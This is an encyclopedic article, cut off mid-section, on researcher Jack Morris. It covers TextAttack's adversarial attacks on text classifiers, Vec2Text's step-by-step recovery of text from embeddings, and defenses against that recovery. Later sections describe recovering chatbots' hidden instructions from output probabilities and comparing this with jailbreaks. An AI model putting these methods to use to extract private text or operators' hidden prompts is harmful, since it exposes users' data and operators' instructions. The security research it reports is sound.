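# Jack Morris: career and research, from adversarial attacks on text classifiers to inversion and memorization

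## Career, advisers and collaborators

Jack Morris, who publishes as John X. Morris, is a machine-learning researcher and a co-founder of Engram, a San Francisco company that trains language models on an organization's own documents. Much of his research is about how much someone can learn about a text, or a body of training data, from the numbers a model produces from it. As an undergraduate he helped create TextAttack, an open-source toolkit for finding inputs that fool text classifiers. As a doctoral student he worked on turning a model's numbers back into words. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues recovered 92% of their 32-token test passages exactly (a token is a word or a piece of one). He later led a study that measured how much a GPT-style language model can memorize and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

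A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed when somebody uses the model. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces to represent a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A vector database stores embeddings and uses them to find texts close in meaning to a query. In an interview on the Latent Space podcast episode *Information Theory for Language Models* (2025), Morris said that some of his papers are about what can be recovered from activations, among which he counts embeddings, and others are about what the weights hold.

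### Virginia and the Google residency

Morris studied computer science and mathematics at the University of Virginia. In *Attack of the C̶l̶o̶n̶e̶s̶ Text!*, a 2020 episode of the podcast Practical AI, he described his first contact with Google. In his second year, he was searching for something like "Python list comprehensions" when the results page slid aside to reveal a terminal window inviting him to take a test. This was Foo Bar, a recruiting tool that Google had hidden in its search engine. Morris spent a few weeks on its coding problems, some of which took him several days each, and gave up at the fourth level on a confusing problem about rabbits. He still got an interview, and then an internship. He said he considered the pop-up lucky because Google did not send many recruiters to Virginia.

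Morris became interested in AI through a plan to build a website that would gather and summarize medical research for ordinary readers. He assumed that the language technology for it already existed, but when he tried skip-thought vectors, an early kind of sentence embedding, he found that many problems were still unsolved. He told Latent Space that he learned most of his machine learning in 2017 and 2018 and started doing research in 2019, at a university where deep learning was still a fairly small field.

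Morris did that research with Yanjun Qi, a computer science professor at Virginia. The dblp bibliography page *John X. Morris* lists four conference and workshop papers from 2020, the year he graduated. Qi is the last author on three of them, the position that usually goes to the senior researcher, and Morris wrote the fourth alone.

After Virginia, Morris joined the Google AI Residency. *Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program* (Meckley, 2019) described it as a 12-month research program that Google had started in 2016 with 27 people and had since expanded to nearly 100 residents in nine locations. Morris expected to stay for a year or a year and a half. He told Practical AI that the residency was "just a research internship, basically", and that he hoped to do a doctorate afterwards.

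It is unclear what he worked on there. dblp lists no publications by Morris for 2021, and his two papers from 2022 are with colleagues at Cornell and Microsoft. In 2025 he said the residency was "mostly during the pandemic" and went straight on to talk about graduate school. The work may have stayed inside Google or led nowhere, as happens fairly often in one-year research posts, and the public record does not favor either explanation.

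### Cornell Tech

Morris began his doctorate in 2021 at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's campus in New York City. He worked there with Alexander "Sasha" Rush and Vitaly Shmatikov, according to AI Engineer's conference biography, *Jack Morris*. Rush works on natural-language processing and Shmatikov on computer security and privacy, and Morris's papers fall roughly where the two fields overlap. If a preprint and its published version count as one work, dblp lists eight papers that Morris wrote with Rush and eight that he wrote with Shmatikov, including three with both.

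Morris told Latent Space that he spent about the first year and a half of graduate school exploring and "coming up with bad ideas", which he wrote up as proposals and his adviser turned down. In his second year he proposed to reverse-engineer text from embeddings as well as anyone could. His adviser told him to do it, and Morris wrote no more proposals after that. The two met every other week, and sometimes agreed that they were both stuck. When Morris had raised his main measure of success from 30 to 35, he thought he was finished, but his adviser objected that nobody would care much about a five-point gain on a problem they had never heard of. Morris was disappointed at the time. He later called the eventual result probably his greatest victory of graduate school, and said it convinced him that he had been right to go.

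Morris kept his medical interest from Virginia. One of the 2022 papers, with Justin Chiu, Ramin Zabih and Rush, is about removing identifying details from text, and a 2024 paper tests whether a language model can re-identify patients from anonymized clinical notes. A short biography from those years, Underline's *John Morris*, lists his interests as machine learning with "applications in privacy and biomedicine". By his third year, his emphasis had shifted. The notice for a talk he gave at his old university, University of Virginia's *Inverting Language Models*, still mentions security and privacy but focuses on systems that search text using embeddings.

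Morris held a Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. He also spent about a third of his PhD as a part-time researcher at FAIR, Meta's Fundamental AI Research group, and the capacity measurement came out of his work there. Odd Lots, Bloomberg's finance podcast, introduced him as a Cornell doctoral candidate and a part-time researcher at Meta when he was a guest. Separately, he worked with Zach Nussbaum, Andriy Mulyar and Brandon Duderstadt of the company Nomic on Nomic Embed, a text-embedding model they built so that others could reproduce its training.

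### A doctorate while research moved into companies

Morris chose academia in 2021 because, he told Latent Space, professors and doctoral students seemed to be doing a lot of the most influential work, and most of it was open. At the time, OpenAI had released GPT-3 but not yet InstructGPT, the version it trained to follow instructions. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, in the middle of his doctorate, and he called it the biggest event of the period "by far". By 2025, he thought his reason for choosing academia largely no longer held. Universities did not always have the resources to answer the questions people now wanted to ask, and much of the fundamental work had moved to companies, which kept most of it to themselves.

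Part of the difficulty was hardware. A professor has to buy GPUs, the chips that train and run these models, on a limited budget, and Morris recalled uncertainty about how many to buy and whether to get last year's or this year's. While universities worked this out, they fell behind on model size. Academic researchers had been using models with about 100 to 200 million parameters, such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, while the companies had moved on to models with 7 or 8 billion and more.

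Morris thought this changed the kind of research one could do. A model with 100 million parameters, he said, will answer George Washington when asked who was president of the United States in 1990, because it has merely learned that the name and the office go together. A model with 8 billion parameters can name every president and every country's capital. He was exaggerating a little, since models of BERT's size do recall some common facts, but his basic point seems right. A researcher who wants to study which facts a model has learned, or how it reasons from them, needs a model that has learned a fair number of them. According to the podcast, academics spent about two years working on smaller models, and "none of it really mattered". Morris said that by mid-2025 university groups could fine-tune and run models with around 8 billion parameters without much trouble.

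Morris also said that graduate students aren't taught to work with large clusters of machines: "they don't teach you anything", even at Stanford. Students learn it from the internet and from each other. Most run their experiments on a single GPU and some on several, but hardly any train a model across more than one machine. Morris still advised newcomers to learn about models, data and training before hardware, although he granted that anyone who really understands the newest GPUs can get hired almost anywhere.

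He gave a younger student more cynical advice, which was to wait for the next big shift and then reimplement it as fast as possible. His example was OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released in September 2024 that set off a rush of papers on how to reproduce it, what data to use and how to evaluate the results. Nobody has much of a head start in a field less than a year old. He doubted that this was the best way to do science, but thought it was probably the best way to get ahead in academia.

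He had not taken that approach himself. He kept working on embeddings after ChatGPT appeared, and said he still had a soft spot for models of 100 million to a billion parameters. This somewhat complicates his own story, because the embedding work that made his name came from a university after the supposed turning point, and it needed neither a giant model nor a company's cluster. He worked with Meta on the capacity measurement, which required training a great many models. So the questions that had moved to the companies were those that take a lot of computing to answer, and a student who picked other questions could still do well.

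### The end of the doctorate

In July 2025 Morris told Latent Space that he would graduate that year. The podcast The Information Bottleneck still introduced him as a doctoral student at Cornell in its November 3 episode, *Adversarial attacks and compression with Jack Morris* (2025). AI Engineer states that he completed the doctorate in 2025, and Engram called him "a Cornell PhD" in its June 2026 announcement. Morris himself wrote that he had "left phd end of 2025", which could mean either that he finished the degree or that he quit.

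No dissertation has been found that would confirm Morris received his degree. dblp listed no thesis by him as of March 31, 2026, and web searches find no Cornell dissertation record under his name. This is weak evidence that he didn't receive it, because dblp's coverage of theses is patchy and Cornell's repository, eCommons, may hold a record that search engines miss. He stopped being a student at the end of 2025, according to all the dated statements. He likely also received the degree, as stated in both the biography and the company's announcement, but people often write or approve such texts about themselves, so an entry in Cornell's records would be better evidence.

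### Engram

In July 2025, the host of Latent Space introduced Morris as a student deciding which AI lab to join. He instead co-founded Engram, which announced its launch with $98 million in funding on June 23, 2026, in a press release published by Venture Capital Access Online as *Engram Launches with $98M to Build AI That Actually Knows Your Organization* (2026). The name is a neuroscience term for the trace a memory leaves in the brain. The company aims to have a model study a customer's documents in advance and keep what it learns, so that it doesn't have to reread them for every question.

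Engram has six founders. Dan Biderman, the chief executive, earned a doctorate in theoretical neuroscience at Columbia and then worked at Stanford under Chris Ré, who is also a co-founder. Sabri Eyuboglu, the chief technology officer, was Ré's doctoral student. Jessy Lin earned a doctorate at Berkeley and, like Morris, did research at FAIR. Scott Linderman is a tenured professor of statistics and neuroscience at Stanford. The investors include General Catalyst, Kleiner Perkins and Sequoia Capital. The individual backers and advisers include Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the Berkeley roboticist Pieter Abbeel. Microsoft, Notion and the legal-software company Harvey became early partners. Microsoft is testing Engram's models within Microsoft 365 and has committed GPU capacity.

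Sources differ on whether Engram dates from 2025 or 2026, but 2025 is more likely. Quartz called the company eight months old at its launch in June 2026, which puts its beginning around October 2025. The heading of AI Engineer's biography of Morris lists 2026 beside his name and company, but the year most likely refers to the conference, and the biography itself gives June 2026 only as the launch date. If the company began in 2025, it existed while Morris was still a student, though he may have joined later. According to General Catalyst's *Our Investment in Engram* (2026), Biderman and Eyuboglu met in Ré's lab and the team then "grew to include" Lin, Morris and Linderman. The investor also counts Morris's work on memorization among the research from which the company's approach developed.

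The table below lists his main collaborators. The names come from the author lists of his papers, except in the Engram row, and are grouped by project rather than employer. Niloofar Mireshghallah, for instance, listed both Meta and Carnegie Mellon as affiliations on a set of slides (Mireshghallah, 2025).

| Period | Main collaborators | Joint work |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2019–2020 | Yanjun Qi, Eli Lifland, Jin Yong Yoo, Jack Lanchantin, Yangfeng Ji, Jake Grigsby | TextAttack and related studies of adversarial examples |
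| Cornell, 2021–2025 | Alexander Rush, Vitaly Shmatikov, Volodymyr Kuleshov, Justin Chiu, Wenting Zhao, Collin Zhang, Rishi Jha, Junjie Oscar Yin, Ramin Zabih | Recovering text from embeddings and model outputs; inferring training data from weights; removing identities from text |
| Meta (FAIR), papers of 2025 and 2026 | Saeed Mahloujifar, Kamalika Chaudhuri, Chuan Guo, Narine Kokhlikyan, Mark Ibrahim, Niloofar Mireshghallah | Measuring memorization; training with very few parameters |
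| Nomic, papers of 2024 and 2025 | Zach Nussbaum, Andriy Mulyar, Brandon Duderstadt | The Nomic Embed model |
| Engram, probably from late 2025 | Dan Biderman, Sabri Eyuboglu, Jessy Lin, Scott Linderman, Chris Ré | Founding the company |

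## Adversarial attacks on text classifiers at Virginia

An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model's answer changes even though the right answer should not. Researchers first studied them in image classifiers. In the best-known case, a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda, but after researchers add faint noise, it confidently labels the photograph a gibbon. Morris told Practical AI in 2020 that the noise may shift a pixel by only one or two steps out of 255, so people can't tell the two pictures apart.

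Changes to a sentence can't be that subtle, because a reader can see every new word or letter, so people have to argue about which changes should leave the answer the same. Morris described two popular views. One lets the attacker replace words with synonyms, since the meaning stays the same. The other allows small typing errors that a person would barely notice, such as "lvoed" for "loved". He found it "really shocking" how many leading models failed on the typos.

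### Which changes count

Morris worked on this problem with his adviser Yanjun Qi and several other students. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, did not try to pick one view. They defined a successful adversarial example as a changed text that fools the model and also meets a stated set of constraints. They sorted the constraints into four groups:

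- Semantics: the new text keeps the meaning of the old one.
- Grammaticality: the change adds no grammatical errors.
- Overlap: the two texts differ by only so many characters.
- Non-suspicion: a reader would not suspect that anyone had altered the text.

They illustrate the constraints with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the first constraint. Changing "Shall I" to "Am I gonna" keeps the meaning, but nobody would believe Shakespeare wrote it. Which constraints matter depends on what the attacker wants. Someone trying to get a copied paper past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar, while someone sharing a pirated PDF may not need to hide the alterations, because readers know about them and don't care.

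The group then checked whether two leading attacks met their intended constraints. Both attacks replace words with synonyms until the classifier's output changes. One, from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) by Moustafa Alzantot and colleagues, uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and combines the most successful ones. The other, TextFooler, which Di Jin and colleagues published in 2019, replaces the most influential words first.

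Alzantot and colleagues had reported from a human study that their examples were similar to the originals. Morris and colleagues objected that such studies usually ask about similarity, and people may call two sentences similar because they share most of their words, even if they mean different things. So they asked paid workers whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70.

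In one example, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's answer changed from positive to negative, which is arguably correct for the new sentence.

The attacks often broke the other constraints too. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people rarely make, like "a grates, lanky flick". The group also showed judges a mix of real film reviews and reviews altered by TextFooler. The judges told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but mistook 43% of the altered reviews for real ones. A separate evaluation, *Elephant in the Room* (2020), found similar problems with most of the attacks it covered. They fooled the classifiers, but the language was often unnatural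 and the original label often no longer fitted.

Morris and colleagues next built a stricter version of TextFooler. Like the original, it compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction and has a maximum of 1. TextFooler's minimum for a substitute word was 0.5. Using human ratings, the group raised the minimum to 0.9 for words and set it at 0.98 for sentences. They also added the grammar checker. The table shows the results for BERT on three sets of reviews.

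| Reviews | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, stricter | Attack success, original | Attack success, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB films | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp businesses | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes films | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

So most of the attack's success had come from changes that people would not accept. The group concluded that models were fairly robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. That conclusion is probably a little too strong, because a strict cut-off also rejects some good synonyms, and a low success rate under it does not show that valid adversarial examples are rare. The word-similarity minimum caused most of the drop in success. When the group removed it and kept the other two checks, success on the same three sets rose back to between 53% and 87%.

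The exercise also showed that TextFooler had reported a higher success rate than the genetic attack because it allowed looser substitutions, not because it searched better. When Morris and colleagues gave both attacks the same constraints, the genetic algorithm succeeded more often, by 95.0% to 91.1% under TextFooler's own rules, although it needed about 40 times as many queries to the model.

### How TextAttack works

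Such comparisons were hard because each team kept its attack in its own code, even though many attacks shared most of their parts. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) split every attack into four components that a researcher could swap independently. On Practical AI, Morris gave the example of the review "I loved the movie Parasite. Best movie I've ever seen." Suppose a classifier correctly labels it positive.

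The goal function defines success, which here means that the classifier no longer labels the text "positive". It also scores each attempt, typically as one minus the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label, so the score rises as the classifier's confidence in that label falls.

The transformation proposes changes. A common one looks up each word's embedding and proposes its nearest neighbors, so "loved" might yield "liked" and "enjoyed". Many attacks use embeddings adjusted with lists of synonyms and antonyms to bring synonyms closer together and move antonyms farther apart.

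The constraints reject unsuitable proposals. They might allow a noun to be replaced only by another noun, prevent changes to common words such as "the", or require the embedding of the whole text to stay close to that of the original.

The search method determines which of the remaining changes to try and which to keep. It might produce "I liked the movie Parasite. Greatest movie I've ever seen." If the classifier labels that review negative, the attack has worked. Morris made up this pair as an illustration and did not report that any particular model failed on it.

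A search method is necessary because the number of combinations quickly grows too large to test them all. The review has ten words. If each word can stay as it is or be replaced with one of 50 substitutes, there are 51^10 versions of the review, or about 10^17. A computer that tested a million versions a second would need nearly 3,800 years. Trying every single-word change takes only 10 × 50 = 500 queries, but one change may not be enough, and there are 112,500 ways to change exactly two words.

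A greedy search avoids this by building up changes one at a time. It tries all 500 single changes, keeps the best one, then tries every change to the other nine words, and so on, for at most 2,750 queries. TextFooler's method needs at most 510. It deletes each word in turn to measure how much the score changes, which takes ten queries, then goes through the words from most to least influential and keeps the best substitute for each. Either method can miss a combination that would have worked.

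Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, measured how much the shortcuts reduce an attack's success rate. In one test they attacked BERT on long Yelp reviews by replacing words with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. Ranking words by deletion succeeded on 54.3% of the reviews and needed an average of 238 queries per success. Beam search, which works like greedy search but keeps the best eight versions at every step, reached 67.3% with 9,674 queries. Particle swarm optimization, which moves a population of texts toward the best versions found so far, reached 74.9% with 28,971. They recommended beam search for a sentence or two and word ranking for longer texts, unless the attacker can make many more queries. They found the genetic algorithm usually a poor choice, because beam search tended to do at least as well with fewer queries.

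The source of the synonyms mattered more than the search method. On the same Yelp reviews, Yoo and colleagues' plain greedy search succeeded 39.5% of the time with neighbors from word embeddings and 93.2% of the time with substitutes from HowNet, a database of word meanings. As with TextFooler, a published success rate means little unless readers know which changes the attack allowed.

### The 2020 release

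Morris and his colleagues released TextAttack as open source in May 2020, after most of a year's work and shortly before he left for the Google residency. Its other authors were Eli Lifland, Jin Yong Yoo, Jake Grigsby and Qi at Virginia, and Di Jin of MIT, the first author of TextFooler. The team rebuilt 16 published attacks from shared components and supplied 82 trained models to test them on. They also included tools for data augmentation, which adds altered copies of existing examples to a training set. In their test, this helped a small classifier most when it had very little data.

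The release also supported adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked versions of its training data. Morris and colleagues tried it on an LSTM, an older kind of neural network for text, with 3,000 training examples. The ordinary model classified 77.3% of test sentences correctly, and TextFooler reduced that to 2.2%. After training against TextFooler, the model got 29.6% right under attack, but its accuracy on unaltered sentences fell to 61.9%. In the *Reevaluating* experiments, by contrast, BERT became no more robust after the group added a fixed batch of adversarial examples to its training set, and results varied a lot between runs. The two experiments used different models, and the LSTM's training regularly generated new attacks, so the results don't strictly contradict each other.

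In another companion paper, *TextAttack*, Morris, Yoo and Qi (2020) described the engineering. Their first version tried to detect what kind of model a user had supplied and format the data to match. "It was ugly, but it worked", they wrote, until the special cases multiplied. They replaced it with a wrapper, a small piece of code for each model that takes a list of texts and returns a list of predictions, so TextAttack never interacts with the model directly. They also stored the model's predictions for reuse. In a test on 100 sentences, the genetic attack made an average of 1,029 queries per sentence, 736 of which were answered from stored predictions.

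All of these numbers describe models from 2020 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current ones. The software is still maintained. Later contributors added support for Chinese and more attacks, and the maintainers published version 0.3.11 in August 2026. On the package page, they warn users to be "EXTREMELY mindful" of the quality of the examples TextAttack generates.

### Was it a jailbreaking package?

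In a November 2025 episode description, the podcast The Information Bottleneck called TextAttack "the first software package for LLM jailbreaking". Jailbreaking means getting a large language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Morris may not have chosen the phrase.

The label has some merit. TextAttack automates the search for an input that gets an unwanted output from a language model, and most of its attacks need only the model's outputs, not its parameters. Some later software for testing chatbots works in basically the same way. Morris also had safety filters in mind. When asked on Practical AI why anyone would attack a text model, he gave the example of someone who wants to get an abusive comment past a site's automatic filter.

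But the label is wrong for the 2020 release. The models it attacked were mainly classifiers such as BERT, with some translation and summarization systems. Morris and colleagues listed five goals for an attack: causing any wrong label, causing a chosen wrong label, shortening a text without changing its label, changing every word of an output, and making an output differ as much as possible from the original. None involves a refusal. There was also hardly anything to jailbreak in May 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Moreover, a classifier fooled by a synonym has misinterpreted the text, whereas a jailbroken chatbot may interpret the request correctly and comply when it shouldn't.

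The claim that TextAttack was first is also doubtful, because Morris and colleagues themselves cited three earlier open-source libraries for adversarial examples in text (Trickster, TEAPOT and AllenNLP Interpret) and claimed only that theirs had a broader scope. A later release added a tool that rewords prompts and collects a large language model's responses, according to QData's *Releases*, the version history kept by Qi's group. That tool only generates variations and doesn't search for a way around a refusal. It would be fair to call TextAttack a forerunner of jailbreaking software.

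### What the failures say about understanding

In 2020, Morris argued on Practical AI that models like GPT-3 and BERT "have no common sense understanding of anything". He said that although they could beat the human score on a benchmark, a tool like TextAttack could help show why they might not understand anything at all. He thought deep learning was certainly part of the way to real understanding, but wasn't sure it was all of it.

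His own experiments support the weaker claim that the models were brittle in places. They could still have understood a good deal elsewhere. When BERT changed its answer on one review in the *Reevaluating* study because "film" had become "films", it was clearly relying on something other than the meaning. But the same study found that most synonym attacks failed once the synonyms had to be good ones, and none of these papers tested GPT-3.

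Morris does not seem to have publicly withdrawn or revised the view. The closest he came was a remark in 2025 about how many more facts the larger models store, which he did not connect to his earlier remarks about understanding.

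## Recovering text from embeddings and model outputs at Cornell

### Removing identities from text

In his early work at Cornell, Morris still changed words to change a model's output, but the output was now a person's identity. In *Unsupervised Text Deidentification*, Morris, Chiu and colleagues (2022) looked for the words that reveal whom a text describes. Organizations that release sensitive documents usually remove a fixed list of identifiers. The US health-privacy rules, HIPAA, list 18, including ages, phone numbers, zip codes and a catch-all for any other unique characteristic. Automatic systems had ignored the catch-all because nobody can list every detail that might identify someone.

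The group tested how much this mattered on Wikipedia biographies, each paired with a profile taken from the box of facts beside the article. They trained a model to match each biography to the right person among 728,321 profiles, hiding random words during training so that it could handle missing text. When they removed all the names of people, places and organizations, the model still identified the right person for 80% of the biographies. When they instead removed every word that also appeared in the person's profile, that fell to 32%.

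To solve this, the group used this model as the opponent. The program finds the word whose removal most reduces the probability of the correct profile, hides it, and repeats until the correct person is no longer among the model's top guesses. This is the greedy search from the word-substitution attacks, and the group ran it with TextAttack's code. The program had to hide 36% of the words to get the share of identifiable biographies below 5%. A simpler method, which hid the words found in the profile and then the rarest remaining words, had to hide 67%.

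Morris and colleagues offered no formal guarantee, and the protection only holds against models like the ones they tested. Someone with a better model might identify people from the remaining words. Morris's next project raised the same problem for embeddings, which many people considered safe because nobody could read them.

### Why inversion looked possible

The proposal that Rush finally approved was to reconstruct text from embeddings. Startups were raising a lot of money for vector databases, and some applications sent these companies embeddings instead of customers' text. Morris told Latent Space that he wanted to know what someone who hacked into such a database would find. Some people in the business apparently thought a hacker would find nothing useful. According to Walsh, in *"Embeddings Aren't Human Readable" And Other Nonsense*, senior leaders at vector-database companies compared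 embeddings to hashes, which are codes designed to be impractical to reverse. Walsh's company sells encryption, so he had a commercial reason to dispute this.

A rough calculation suggested that an embedding could hold enough information to recover a short text. An OpenAI embedding of the time had 1,536 numbers, which at 16 bits each makes 24,576 bits, or about 3 kilobytes. (Morris mistakenly said 20 kilobytes on the podcast. His 2024 article in The Gradient, *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?*, gives the correct total, for 768 numbers at 32 bits each.) Picking one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so a text of 32 tokens needs only about 480 bits, roughly a fiftieth of what the embedding can hold.

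An embedding model can discard information, so that doesn't prove the text can be recovered from the embedding. Better evidence came from the group's first attempt, a model trained to produce the text directly from the embedding. It recovered only the topic and some of the words. When the group embedded its guesses, the results were close to the target embeddings but not identical. The embeddings therefore contained information that distinguished the wrong text from the right one, and the model wasn't using it.

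For months the score stayed near 30 on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences two texts share. In the published results, the direct model scored 31.9, or 34.5 when it generated several candidates and kept the one with the closest embedding. The second figure may be the 35 that Morris once thought was enough. He tried other architectures, training changes and ways of generating text before he found a method that reached 97.3.

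### How Vec2Text works

The method, Vec2Text, looks for the text whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the target. There are about 10^144 possible texts of 32 tokens, so nobody can try them all. Morris and colleagues instead trained one model to make a first guess and another to improve it:

1. The first model turns the target embedding into a text. For the main experiment, the group trained it on 5 million Wikipedia passages and their embeddings.
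2. The attacker embeds this guess with the same embedding model that produced the target.
3. The attacker subtracts the guess's embedding from the target, which shows how far off the guess is and in which direction.
4. The second model receives both embeddings, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and writes a corrected text.
5. The attacker embeds the corrected text and repeats the process, for up to 50 rounds.

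In one example, the target was a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on August 25, 1954. The first guess had the right name but described him only as an artist born in Erlangen on August 11, 1974. Its similarity to the target was 0.85. The second guess got the year and profession right but still had the wrong day and town. The third lacked only a comma, and the fourth was exact.

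Embedding each guess was essential. In one test, the method recovered 52% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, but a version that corrected its guesses without embedding them recovered only 4.2%. The first guess hardly mattered, since the method recovered 50% of texts exactly after 20 rounds when it started from random tokens, compared with 51.6% when it started from a proper guess. Following several candidate texts at once raised exact recovery in the main results from 40.6% to 92%.

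### What it recovered

The 92% figure is for 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base, an open model from Google. The training data also came from Wikipedia. Recovery was lower for OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and fell steeply as passages got longer. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis and Langerak, 2025) repeated the tests with the models Morris's group had released.

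| Embedding model and text | Length in tokens | Exact recovery, 2023 | Exact recovery, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, Wikipedia | 32 | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| OpenAI, web passages | about 32 | 60.9% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI, web passages | about 81 | 8.0% | 8.1% |

Morris's group never released the model it had trained for OpenAI embeddings of short texts, so Seputis and Langerak had to use the one trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, which worked badly on short ones. The poor result in the middle row therefore leaves the 60.9% unconfirmed, but it isn't a failed replication. The matching rows show that the released models work as reported, but not that someone else could train equally good ones. The replication scored well below the original on several collections unlike the training data. On a set of biomedical articles, its BLEU score was 8.6, compared with the 22.8 that Morris's group had reported.

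Morris and colleagues also tried Vec2Text on hospital notes, which are closer to the data people worry about. The notes came from a public database with the patients' names removed, so the team used a version in which other researchers had inserted fake names. They cut each note to 32 tokens and kept only notes that contained a name. Vec2Text recovered 89% of the full names and 26% of the notes exactly, though its models had trained on Wikipedia. Its errors could be close to the original, as when it turned "Rhona Arntson" into "Rhona Arpson". Because the fake names were new to the notes, the method must have got them from the embeddings.

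Passwords, which carry little meaning, were harder to recover. In Seputis and Langerak's tests, the released OpenAI model recovered 36% of weak passwords and 4% of strong ones, while the GTR model recovered none.

Newer embedding models are vulnerable too. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and a model from Mistral. With the OpenAI model, they recovered 47.4% of short health-related prompts, 24.5% of general prompts and 9.8% of code snippets, ignoring capitalization. They warned against comparing these figures with the 92%, because their tests used different texts and only five rounds of correction with a single candidate. Many of the health prompts probably followed stock patterns like "What are the symptoms of", which makes them easier to guess. The training took about two and a half days on five GPUs,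 which a determined attacker could easily afford.

*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a different kind of text generator and reports accuracies of 75% to 81% on recent models from Alibaba, Google and Jina AI. These figures are probably the share of individual tokens recovered, which would be much less impressive than recovering the same share of whole texts.

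Nobody has shown anything similar for long documents. At 15 bits per token, 24,576 bits could hold only about 1,640 tokens. English compresses well, so the theoretical limit is higher, but in practice exact recovery almost never succeeded at 81 tokens. Morris told Latent Space that there was "no way" to get a whole book back from an embedding of 500 numbers. However, many systems split documents into passages before embedding them, and some passages are short enough to be at risk.

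### Noise and other defenses

The simplest defense is to add random noise to each embedding. Morris and colleagues tested this on GTR-base, using a standard measure of how well a search ranks relevant documents. Noise of 0.01 reduced BLEU from 80 to 10, while the search score only fell from 0.302 to 0.296. Noise of 0.1 ruined the search. (In their main text they wrote that search survives 0.1, but their full results contradict this, and they probably meant 0.001.)

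The attacker in the 2023 noise test had trained only on clean embeddings, and the group acknowledged that an attacker who trained with noise might do better. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes such an attack, which learns to remove Gaussian noise without seeing a clean embedding. It improved BLEU by about 154% over an earlier inversion method. A large relative gain from a low score may still leave most of the text unrecovered, so noise probably still offers some protection, though less than the 2023 test suggested.

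Tests of two other defenses also show only that they work against an attacker who doesn't know about them. Seputis and Langerak rounded the numbers in each embedding to 8 bits, which reduced BLEU from 59 to 19 on one collection and barely affected search. On another collection, BLEU fell only from 36 to 27. *Transform Before You Query* (2025) proposes altering embeddings before they reach the database, and reports that this reduced Vec2Text's BLEU from 52 to below 3 and search accuracy by about 1%.

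In *Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who has the defense and trains against it. They pass embeddings through a network that weakens their link to the original words, and report protecting over 95% of tokens. That is a strong result if it holds up, though the remaining tokens could include sensitive details such as a patient's name. In *The Emperor's New Embeddings*, Fitzsimons (2026) argues that disguising a model's inputs doesn't make them private, and that vendors of such tools measure privacy badly.

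Morris and colleagues recommended protecting embeddings as carefully as the text itself. This advice still seems right, because it doesn't require predicting what future attackers will be able to do.

Morris and colleagues published the paper at EMNLP, a language-processing conference held in Singapore in December 2023. It is unclear whether companies took the advice. Morris later told Latent Space that he and his colleagues had talked to vector-database companies and "I think some of them changed their privacy policies". He named no company, and no public statement seems to confirm his recollection, but it may well be true, since companies often revise such policies without giving a reason.

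Morris also described a benign use of Vec2Text by other researchers, who were trying to remove information about gender from embeddings. They embedded a sentence about a woman who is a doctor, applied their procedure and ran Vec2Text on the result. It produced a sentence about a "person" who is a doctor, which was readable evidence that the procedure worked.

### Recovering prompts from probabilities

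A chatbot's operator often puts hidden instructions before the user's message. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked whether the model's output reveals them. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Meta's Llama-2, which they studied, has 32,000 possible tokens, so each step produces 32,000 probabilities. Most are close to zero, but the tiny differences between them still depend on earlier words. When the group replaced one word near the start of a text with a synonym, they could detect the change in the probabilities many words later.

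They trained a model on about 2.3 million prompts to turn these numbers back into text. It recovered 27% of test prompts exactly from the basic 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 23% from the chat version. A jailbreak instead asks the model directly for its instructions. The best of 20 jailbreaks, chosen after seeing the results, recovered 36.5% of prompts exactly from the basic model, but none of the 20 recovered any exactly from the chat version. So inversion is most useful when a model's training makes it refuse to repeat its instructions.

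Many services don't show users all the probabilities. But if a service lets users raise the score of a chosen token, an attacker can find the smallest boost that makes the token the most likely one and calculate its original probability from that. Doing this for 32,000 tokens at 16 bits of precision takes about 512,000 queries, which is possible but easy to notice.

In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir and Morris (2025) recovered prompts using the probabilities from several steps of the output instead of one. Their method recovered the exact prompt 2 to 3.5 times as often as earlier methods, and in one case raised the rate from 17% to 60%.

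### Embeddings from an unknown model

Vec2Text requires the attacker to know which model made the embeddings and be able to query it many times, a weakness Morris said people kept raising. A company that trained its own private embedding model would seem to be safe.

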